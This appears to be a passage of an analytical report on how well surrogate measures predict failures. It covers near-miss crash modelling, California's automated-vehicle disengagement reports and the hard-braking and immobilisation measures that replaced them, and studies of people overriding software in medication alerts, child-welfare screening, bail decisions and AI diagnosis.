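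In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) ran an early test at twelve junctions with traffic lights. They measured post-encroachment times over eight hours and used them to predict collisions between vehicles crossing at right angles. At seven junctions, the prediction fell within the confidence interval from past crash records. If these were the usual 95 percent intervals, perfect predictions would have fallen within them at about eleven junctions.

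Seven out of twelve is a respectable result for eight hours of watching traffic, but the predictions were very uncertain. Songchitruksa and Tarko calculated that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) used about three hours of lane changes at each of 29 sites. Its crash estimates also varied so much that it recommended comparing sites by how severe their rare close calls were likely to be, without converting these into crash estimates.

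Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried to predict crash frequency from simulated close calls instead of real ones. They simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds with a machine learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. For each junction, they ran five one-hour simulations, fitted an extreme value curve to the close calls in each run and averaged the predictions. The average for every junction fell within the 95 percent interval from police records.

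The test was easy to pass, though, because the five junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years, which made the intervals wide. At a junction with one crash a year, any prediction between 0.21 and 2.92 counted as correct. The average error was 0.61 crashes a year, and predicting the same average rate for every junction would have been just as accurate. But that method requires crash records, which don't exist for the unbuilt junctions the simulation is meant to assess. Separate predictions are available for four junctions, which each had between one and eight recorded crashes, and the simulation correctly identified the worst of them.

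The predictions depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the curve. When they combined the close calls from all five runs and fitted one curve, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. At one junction, the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, although the simulated traffic was the same.

### From human drivers to automated cars

Salah and colleagues list time to collision as applicable to both automated and human-driven vehicles, but the source they cite for this dates from 1994. Automated cars may brake and keep their distance differently from people, and either difference can change the number of near-crashes without proportionally changing the risk of a crash.

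Suppose an automated car leaves longer gaps than a human driver and brakes firmly whenever its software is unsure about an object ahead. It will have fewer short times to collision but more hard braking, so it will look safer than a human driver by the first measure and more dangerous by the second. The braking could be harmless on an empty road and cause a rear-end crash in heavy traffic. The Android Auto results don't provide a rate for converting California's new hard-braking reports on automated cars into crash risk. Arora and Li limit their findings to the risk of particular roads and draw no conclusions about driving behaviour in general.

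Researchers already use automated cars to record close calls. Anis and colleagues fitted extreme value curves to data from Waymo's sensors and reported that their best models improved a measure of statistical fit by 6 to 11 percent. A better fit to close calls doesn't show that the predicted crashes happened. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) applied a similar method to 28 sites along a Miami boulevard and reported AUROC scores of 0.75 to 0.89. It defines crash risk as the chance that time to collision falls below a critical threshold, so high scores mean that the model is good at predicting close calls. Both studies use automated cars mainly to measure traffic, which is different from checking whether an automated car's own close calls predict its own crashes.

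The Leeds simulations offer an indirect warning about that second task. Liu and colleagues' machine learning model simulated close calls realistically, but not crashes. At the junction with the most real crashes, the simulated vehicles crashed at a rate equal to 47,304 a year, compared with a real figure of 2.67. The extreme value curve fitted to the same vehicles' close calls predicted 4.25. That was roughly right for human drivers but about 11,000 times too low for the simulated drivers whose close calls were used to fit the curve.

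Liu and colleagues think the model had seen too few crashes in its training data to learn how people cause them. The model was a traffic simulator, not robotaxi software, and its crash rate would be too high for a car on the road. Still, it shows that a machine can learn to imitate human near misses while failing in ways that those near misses don't predict.

Liu and colleagues also simulated drivers that follow fixed rules, and these caused the opposite problem. They never crashed, and their times to collision fell into separate clumps instead of a smooth range. The extreme value predictions were either zero or mathematically invalid. The default settings may be at fault, since earlier researchers had made the same kind of model work by adjusting it to traffic at each junction. But rule-following drivers won't necessarily produce the smooth curve that extreme value theory relies on.

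A more basic problem is that a car measuring its own close calls can miss some of them. If its software fails to detect a cyclist, the car won't brake, and its log won't show a short time to collision because the cyclist isn't in it. A human driver may also fail to react, but in the 100-Car study a video camera was still recording. Roadside sensors could provide a separate record for automated cars, but Salah and colleagues warn that tracking software tends to lose road users where their paths conflict, which is where the close calls are.

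## Human takeovers of automated cars

When a car's software misses a cyclist, a person behind the wheel may still notice and brake. Companies that test automated cars on public roads employ safety drivers for this purpose, and the drivers' takeovers can reveal dangers missing from the car's own log. From 2014 until April 2026, California required these companies to report their disengagements. Zhao and colleagues call disengagements the most widely reported statistics on automated cars.

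### What the reports counted

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a testing permit to report its autonomous miles and its disengagements once a year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of a disengagement, which occurred when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car without a driver, it occurred when someone had to switch off the technology to keep people safe. Companies operating under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service, did not have to report disengagements from that service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, and the reports left out whatever part of those miles was commercial service.

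In some takeovers, the car's software detects a fault and hands over control. In others, the driver takes control after seeing a danger or just feeling uneasy. The company may also plan some takeovers, for example because the test route ends in a car park that the software can't handle, and these aren't a sign of danger.

The old legal definition seems to exclude planned takeovers. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) for the new rules describes it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". If the regulator read the definition more broadly than its wording suggests, companies probably also differed in which takeovers they counted, so two companies with identical cars could have reported very different rates.

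The share of takeovers started by the car rather than the test driver also varied. Google's cars handed over control 272 times in 15 months and test drivers chose to intervene 69 times, according to *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, a press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The car therefore started 80 percent of the takeovers. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) cites a study of the reports up to 2020 in which test drivers started 80 percent. Google was only one company, so the difference doesn't establish a trend, but the two takeover totals clearly measure different things.

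The written explanations were often poor. Ward found that 21 companies used only 312 different descriptions for the 6,584 disengagements in their 2023 reports. Consumer Watchdog noted that the DMV had made eight companies, including Waymo and Cruise, clarify vague entries in their 2017 reports. Other researchers tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into simulated test scenarios, but many didn't contain enough detail to reconstruct the event.

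### One accident per 178 disengagements

Ward summarises the main earlier analyses and adds one of the 2023 reports:

| Reports covered | Main finding |
|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2015 | Accidents correlated strongly with autonomous miles, and drivers who trusted the car less took over sooner |
| Up to January 2017 | One accident per 178 disengagements |
| Up to November 2018 | Cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways |
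| Up to 2019 | Takeovers started by the car fell as companies gained experience, while the rate of takeovers started by drivers stayed high |
| Up to 2020 | Test drivers started 80 percent of disengagements |
| 2023 | More than half of disengagements involved decisions that departed from expected safe behaviour |

The finding about streets and freeways conflicts with Claims Journal (2020), which reported that people usually intervene less on highways than in congested cities. Both findings could be right, but about different companies. If a company with unreliable software tests mostly on freeways and one with good software tests mostly in San Francisco, the pooled data will make freeways look harder than they are. Because companies test in different places, ranking them by disengagement rate is also of little use.

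The ratio of 1 accident to 178 disengagements suggests that takeovers usually ended safely. It would be the probability that a disengagement ends in an accident only if every accident followed a disengagement. But a car can be hit from behind at a red light, for example, without anyone having touched the controls.

The ratio of accidents to disengagements also depends on how readily drivers intervene. If drivers took over twice as often and the extra takeovers were all unnecessary, there would be one accident per 356 disengagements, but the car would be no safer.

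The most important thing missing from the ratio is what would have happened without the driver. If nobody had intervened, 178 takeovers might have led to two crashes or to 50. A company that wants to remove the driver needs to know which, and it could estimate this by simulating the seconds after each takeover without the intervention. The public reports contained too little detail for anyone else to do so.

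### Why a falling rate can mislead

Disengagement rates tend to fall as companies gain experience. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis by Banerjee and co-authors that found this over three years of testing. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is wrong and potentially dangerous to take a falling rate as evidence that the cars are getting safer.

The takeover rate can be too high or too low as a measure of danger. A driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable, or because a new traffic pattern looks too difficult for the car when the car would have coped. These takeovers raise the rate. At other times neither the driver nor the car notices a danger, and nothing happens because the other road user was lucky. The rate misses these events. The two errors may not cancel out, and the reports don't show how large either one is.

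The errors also change as the car improves. The driver may grow complacent, like the nurses in the override example, or may notice a problem but trust the car to solve it.

Suppose a test car makes 10 dangerous errors per 100,000 miles and its driver catches 9 of them. A year later, the car makes 5 per 100,000 miles and the driver catches 3. Takeovers have fallen by two thirds, but the car's errors have only halved. Uncaught errors have doubled from 1 to 2, so the road test has become more dangerous even though the car would now be safer on its own.

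Automatic safeguards have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that a safeguard's chance of success depends on which failures the main software produces. An emergency brake might handle nearly all of the old software's errors, then do badly with a new version that makes fewer but more unusual ones.

Publishing the takeover rate can do harm, because it gives companies an incentive to lower the rate without improving the car. A company could move its tests to quieter roads or tell its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Telling drivers to wait would be especially bad because it would make the tests riskier.

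If takeovers are recorded perfectly, their rate can still fall over many software updates even though some of those updates made the car worse. The public will ride in the latest version, which has the shortest record.

Suppose a company's trend predicts one disengagement per 10,000 miles after its next update, but a mistake in the update makes the true rate three times as high. The car would still have about a 55 percent chance of driving its first 2,000 miles without a disengagement, in which case the forecast would look fine. A mistake that affected only rare and serious failures could go unnoticed for much longer.

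Zhao and colleagues say a trend could support a safety claim if there were sound evidence that every update made the car more reliable. They know of no argument that establishes this and think one may be infeasible. Testing each new version in simulators and rerunning old failures would help, but a simulator covers only the situations someone has put into it.

### What takeovers are still good for

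Takeovers are still useful. Zhao and colleagues accept that many of them are near misses, and that studying them can show how far a car with no accidents still is from its safety target. It also lets engineers correct faults before they hurt anyone. If a driver brakes for a cyclist and the recording shows that the software had mistaken the cyclist for part of a parked van, the engineers have a fault to fix, even if they don't know how often it happens or whether drivers in general intervene too much.

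Records of takeovers can also show which part of the software needs work. Ward traced 1,926 of the 3,566 entries in the largest group of 2023 disengagements to wrong predictions that led the car to plan a poor path, which suggests that prediction was a major weakness. But companies wrote their descriptions from templates, so a stock phrase from one large company could account for much of the total.

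To plan tests, engineers can use past trends to forecast disengagements with a reliability growth model, a statistical model of how failures become rarer as developers find and fix faults. The model estimates how quickly the gaps between past failures are growing and extends that pattern forward. The engineers then compare its earlier forecasts with what happened and correct for any consistent error, a step called recalibration.

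Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports and found that recalibration improved the forecasts. A company could use these forecasts to decide how many test drivers to hire or how many miles to schedule. A wrong forecast wastes some money in those cases, but it could kill someone if the company used it to decide whether to remove the driver.

A growth model might also supply the starting belief for Zhao and colleagues' cautious method of combining road tests with other evidence. The company would first have to remove the needless takeovers from its data and add the dangers that nobody noticed. It would also have to show that the model's predictions made with 99 percent confidence are right about 99 percent of the time. Researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence levels.

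### California's new measures

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 would have expanded disengagement reporting and made it monthly. Companies had disliked the reports for years. The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes one chief executive who called them "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a car was ready for commercial use. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, also questioned whether they were a valid way to assess safety in *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

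Volkswagen's American arm suggested that companies report hard braking, system failures and traffic violations instead of disengagements. Waymo wanted experienced companies to report how their crash rates compared with those of human drivers, instead of reporting disengagements or braking. The California DMV agreed to drop disengagements in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), and the final rules followed on 28 April 2026. The DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because so many takeovers were precautionary or routine.

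The DMV rejected Waymo's crash comparison because small fleets can't produce enough crashes for a statistically significant result. The new rules let a company move on from tests with a driver after 50,000 miles in ordinary-sized vehicles. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that human drivers have a reported crash about once in 530,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have nearly a 40 percent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash, so a regulator that relied on crash data would learn very little before tests with a driver ended.

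The new rules require companies to report their crashes and miles, along with three other kinds of event:

| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A driver takes over because a malfunction or loss of performance prevents the software from driving reliably | Cars with a human driver |
| Immobilisation | A car stops in an active travel lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely | Driverless cars |
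| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | Cars on a testing permit, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more |

The first measure removes planned takeovers and most needless ones, which addresses one of the two errors that Zhao and colleagues describe, but it does not address dangers that the driver misses. It also gives the company more room for judgement. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, did not necessarily oppose the switch, but it warned in its *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025) that "system failure" appeared "entirely subjective" and might be an even worse term than "disengagement".

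Even when every part of a car is working as designed, the software may wrongly expect a pedestrian to stop, so that the driver has to brake. The company could report this as a loss of performance, or it could attribute the braking to the driver's caution and leave it out. Wrong predictions like this were Ward's largest category of disengagements, so much of the most useful information could disappear from the public record. In the new reports, companies must give the place, time and cause of each failure in plain language, which would be an improvement on the old templates if they comply.

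Immobilisations are easier to recognise, and they can also affect people outside the car. The reports must include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked emergency vehicles and whether it stopped on rail tracks. An immobilisation doesn't always indicate that the software is dangerous. In 2023, for example, activists immobilised cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

SFMTA found a large gap in the definition. A car waiting for advice from a remote worker might not count as unable to continue, even if it blocks the road for half an hour. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The Assembly's briefing uses this as an example of immobilisation, but also reports that the cars eventually completed their trips. Any that drove away by themselves after getting advice would probably not have met the new definition.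 A report designed to catch this kind of warning could therefore miss most of the largest known example.

Hard braking needs the least judgement, because the car can measure it automatically. The threshold is about half the acceleration due to gravity (0.5 g), well above the 0.3 g that Google used in its study of human drivers. Waymo asked for a threshold of 8 metres per second squared (about 0.8 g), together with a larger drop in speed, and estimated that this would remove more than 98 percent of the reported events. The DMV refused because the change would exclude too many safety-relevant conflicts and early signals.

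Some direct evidence links braking to crashes involving automated cars. The Assembly's briefing cites a study in which 58 percent of the automated-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators investigated Cruise in 2023 after complaints of inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end collisions, and closed the case after Cruise recalled its software to fix the fault. Hard braking contributed to those collisions. SFMTA supported using hard braking as a leading indicator, but noted that a sudden stop can result from either excellent driving or a failure to slow down earlier.

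Its main objection was to the speed limit. Apart from freeways, San Francisco has almost no roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more, although more automated driving has taken place there than anywhere else in California. A car could brake hard for pedestrians in the city every day without triggering a report. Cars are least likely to hit pedestrians on freeways. The rule also excludes commercial service, which accounts for most of the robotaxi trips the public takes.

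Other critics wanted to keep the old measure as well. In its *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), the county's transport authority asked for disengagement rates alongside rates of crashes, injuries, deaths and immobilisations, in both testing and commercial service. The governor had already vetoed a bill to extend disengagement reports to commercial service. Consumer Watchdog had long defended the reports as "a window into the state of self-driving technology".

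The DMV was right that the disengagement rate measured safety poorly, but this was a weaker reason to stop collecting reports of individual disengagements. A better report could have separated planned, precautionary and necessary takeovers and described each one. The new measures may do some of this. Companies had 120 days to start reporting, so the data begin in late August 2026 at the earliest. Nobody has yet shown that any of the three measures predicts crashes in automated cars.

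### When nobody sits behind the wheel

A driverless car has no one on board to take over, so companies use remote workers. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, such as a different route round a blocked street, while the software keeps driving. A remote driver steers or brakes the car from a distance. Both can help with situations the software recognises as difficult.

A request for assistance is similar to a takeover started by the car. Nothing adequately replaces the takeovers that drivers started, which made up 80 percent of the total in the reports up to 2020. Many were needless, but some of the others were responses to dangers that the software had not noticed. A drop in requests could mean that the software has improved or that it has become more confident in its mistakes. A developer could also halve the request rate by raising the level of doubt at which the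 car asks for help.

A car's request for help also doesn't ensure a good outcome, as the Austin school bus case showed. Response times matter too, and the power cut put them under unusual strain. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. They made only about one call for every 50 long stops, so a city relying on its call records would have greatly underestimated the problem. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, but the rule doesn't cover how quickly they answer their own cars.

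California's data cover automated-car crashes and miles driven, but the state's new reports don't count assistance requests. An immobilisation report must describe earlier attempts to move the car, but a request that solves the problem isn't recorded. Crash data are much easier to find. Companies across the United States reported 927 automated-car crashes to federal regulators in the year before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. To test whether requests predict crashes, researchers would need both counts for the same company, city and period, along with the miles driven.

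Regulators can act on stalled cars without a measured rate of stalls, as they did with Cruise. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise lost its driverless permit after a serious crash that October and later closed its robotaxi service, so it no longer produces data to compare with Waymo's.

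When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. The service's crash record therefore reflects the performance of both the car and the monitor, as it would with a safety driver. Judging the car alone would require a record of each time the monitor stepped in and what would otherwise have happened. California's reporting rules can't provide that record because they don't apply in Texas.

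## Overrides of automated advice in hospitals, courts and child protection

In hospitals, courts and child protection, researchers can often check whether an override was right, because records show what happened afterwards to the patient, defendant or family. Records of car takeovers rarely show whether the driver was right to step in.

### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the hospital's software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts badly with another. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, not AI models. The doctor can change the order or override the warning.

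*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found alert override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. A major reason is that many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of them. About half of all the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners. Doctors who see this many false alarms may develop alert fatigue and start to dismiss alerts without considering them, including the few that matter.

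To find out how many overrides are mistakes, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's record and judge each override against written criteria. The reviewers usually agree with each other, but the results differ enormously between studies:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
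| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Reviewers judged about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate. The figure was 98 percent for warnings about duplicate drugs and 2.2 percent for suggestions to change a drug because of poor kidney function. The second figure is below the range in the table. A single override rate for the hospital would have counted doctors dismissing useless warnings together with doctors ignoring good advice.

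Two studies in intensive care checked whether mistaken overrides hurt patients. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and found the vast majority of overrides appropriate and harmless. It identified seven adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine) in its sample, though these were more likely after mistaken overrides.

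Wong and co-workers then ran a larger study, also included in Poly and colleagues' review, in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Doctors overrode 88.5 percent of the alerts. Two pharmacists examined 2,448 of these overrides and judged 81.6 percent appropriate. There were 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference was still about sixfold after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness.

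The people who judged whether a patient had been harmed didn't know whether the override had been classed as appropriate, which makes the result more credible. But 52 of the 56 events were only possible cases of harm from the drug. The most common event was a long QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The pharmacists' criteria also included the patient's QT interval before the drug. Patients who started with a long one were probably more likely both to have an override classed as inappropriate and to have a worrying reading later, so the sixfold gap may exaggerate the effect of the override.

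The study links harm to inappropriate overrides rather than to a high override rate. Doctors in these units overrode only 2.3 percent of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, the lowest rate for any type of alert, but the pharmacists judged 86 percent of those overrides inappropriate.

### A fault in a child welfare score

Medication studies rely on a reviewer's opinion of who was right. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers another way to test whether people override software more often when it is wrong.

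The county's hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began using a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the predicted chance that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If the score for removal was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

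The tool drew on records of welfare, criminal justice and health services, but a fault made some of its database queries return zeros. Some families therefore received wrong scores, though most of these were close to the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

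The fault accidentally created a natural experiment, because two families could have the same score on the screen but different correct scores. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the rest. If staff had simply followed the screen, the two rates would have been equal.

Staff were also better at rejecting false alarms than chance would explain. They overrode 34 percent of all the tool's flags for mandatory investigation, but 43 percent of the mistaken ones.

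The outcomes of the investigations suggest that staff had noticed real risks. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

This is good evidence that overrides can point to errors, but the conditions were favourable. The fault corrupted the tool's inputs without altering the original records, which staff could still read. The staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and people hired later may be less able to work without it. "Wrong" means only that the score differed from the one the model would have produced from the right inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and this study can't show whether staff would notice.

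The signal was also much clearer in individual cases than it would be in a monthly total. Suppose staff override 43 percent of wrong flags and 30 percent of correct ones. If the share of wrong flags doubled from 10 to 20 percent, the override rate would rise only from 31.3 to 32.6 percent, which a manager would probably dismiss as noise. Staff appear to have corrected many scores one at a time without realising that the software was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs.

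### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

Unlike a hotline worker, who can check a score against a family's history, a bail judge has to predict whether a defendant will return to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. For each defendant, an algorithm recommended release or detention until trial. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release, 54 percent of those to detain, and 18 percent overall.

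By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Researchers can count misconduct among the people a judge released. But if a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe what that person would have done. The share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0 percent, if all the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, to 98 percent, if none would have.

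Angelova and colleagues used the court's case assignments to narrow this range. People arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, while others were much stricter.

The researchers first took all defendants at or below a given risk score. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group that the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a straight line through the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if the misconduct rate were 13 percent for judges who released 80 percent of the group and 14 percent for those who released 90 percent, the line would reach 15 percent at 100 percent. The algorithm would produce the same misconduct rate with its cut-off at that risk score, because it would release the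 whole group.

The researchers repeated this for other scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each release rate. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being more lenient.

They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than releasing the same number of defendants at random. The second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The rate was 15.9 percent among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released. The two rates could be equal within the margin of error, but even then the judges would have been no better than chance at choosing whom to detain.

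These results rely on extending lines beyond most of the data. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and used best- and worst-case assumptions for the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges might have had another goal, such as preventing violence, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes.

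The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, so their success was probably not just luck. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for similar kinds of defendants. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

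The child welfare and bail studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people override more often when a score is wrong, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether overriding leads to better decisions. People can be good at sensing that the software is wrong and still choose poorly when they override it.

### Doctors who reject AI diagnoses

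In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images, then saw an AI system's diagnosis for each image and could change their own. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases, accepting its diagnosis in 395 of them and rejecting it in 104.

The AI's diagnosis was correct 95.9 percent of the time when clinicians accepted it, but when they rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct only 31.7 percent of the time. A hospital that looked only at these results might want to stop clinicians from overriding the AI.

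But the AI must have been wrong whenever a clinician rejected its diagnosis and reached the right one. So it was wrong in at least 31.7 percent of the rejected cases, compared with 4.1 percent of the accepted ones. The overrides were a useful guide to which diagnoses needed a second look, even though most led to a wrong diagnosis.

The result also depends on how researchers define an override. In another 33 cases, clinicians started with the right diagnosis, saw that the AI agreed and then switched to a wrong one. The 104 rejections exclude these cases because the clinicians initially agreed with the AI. Including them would lower the minimum share of rejected AI diagnoses that were wrong from 32 to 24 percent.

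Other studies measure only part of this. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, which used videos of an oesophageal condition, 15.95 percent of decisions went against correct AI guidance. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a new system for scoring the AI's confidence cut overrides from 87.64 to 33.29 percent, and to 1.7 percent for the most confident predictions. As in the earlier triage example, such a drop is an improvement only if the software was right.

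### Whether a trend in overrides has given warning

There seems to be no published case of a hospital discovering that an AI model was failing from a change in its override rate. Few hospitals publish the figures that would make this possible. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies and found only four that reported how often clinicians overrode the AI's alerts. The rates ranged from 12 to 38 percent.

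The closest example involves ordinary alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert over six months. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection.

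The researchers found no error in the alert's code. The hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around the same time, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who thought infection surveillance wasn't their job. The researchers recommended sending it only to infection control staff.

This warning came from the number of overrides. The override rate would have been much less helpful, because it has almost no room to rise when people already override nearly every alert. The rate averaged 95.3 percent for the three alerts whose override numbers rose sharply, including this one, and 95.0 percent for the eight most overridden alerts with stable numbers.

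Brigham and Women's Hospital saw a larger change when it replaced its own software with a commercial system in 2015. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and override rates rose for some types of alert. The new system lacked the adjustments that the hospital had made to the old one over the years, and the extra overrides correctly indicated that the alerts had got worse. Reviewers judged 27 percent of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate under the old system and 87.5 percent under the new one, mainly because the new system raised many trivial alerts about potassium and magnesium.

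Overrides can also stay low after a tool changes drastically. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool used in American immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and supervisors became more likely to reverse the officers' decisions to release. The override rate in final decisions would therefore have given little sign of how much the tool had changed.

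People may follow a recommendation because disagreeing is risky for them, not because they think it is right. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the drop in overrides reflected the elections rather than the quality of the algorithm.

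Some failures produce no overrides because the alert a doctor might have overridden never appears. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults in hospital alerts often last for long periods and that missing alerts are the hardest to detect.

### Which breakdowns make an override rate informative

The reason for an override can show whether the person disagreed with the advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode a blood pressure alert 59.6 percent of the time. In 88 percent of these overrides, they said they would measure the pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Doctors were mostly postponing a decision, so these overrides are weak evidence that the recommendation was bad.

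Menus of override reasons can miss most of the useful information. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) reports that doctors at one hospital could label an alert an "Inaccurate warning", but did so for only 268 of 26,501 overrides in intensive care. The label was reliable for allergy alerts, where reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 labelled overrides, but not for interaction alerts, where they agreed with none of the 15.

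Comments in the doctors' own words worked better. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues examined 120 alert rules that had each attracted at least ten comments and found that 75 were broken or needed improvement. One rule kept recommending beta blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol, because the software had filed carvedilol under a different class. Doctors responded with comments such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid".

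Aaron and colleagues then tested whether they could have found the faulty rules automatically. Ranking the rules by how often doctors commented was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.487. Ranking them by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation scored 0.723, and 16 of the top 20 rules had a fault. The angry comments also revealed rules that had been broken from the start, which looking for a change in the trend would have missed. The hospital now emails all the comments to its alerts team every day, with the angry ones highlighted.

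Breaking down override rates by user helps separate a problem with the software from a problem with a few people. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that the 25 heaviest overriders dismissed 95.0 percent of kidney alerts, compared with 78.9 percent in a group that overrode less often. But 544 of the 584 prescribers had received 20 alerts or fewer in three years, too few to judge most individuals.

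An individual's override rate also doesn't measure skill, as the bail judges showed. Hospitals should record how often each group of users is right when it rejects the AI's advice. In the ear study, professors reached the correct final diagnosis in 42 percent of the cases where they rejected the advice, while junior residents did so in 17 percent. A cluster of rejections by professors would be a better reason to inspect the model than a cluster by junior residents, although these percentages come from only 26 and 48 rejections.

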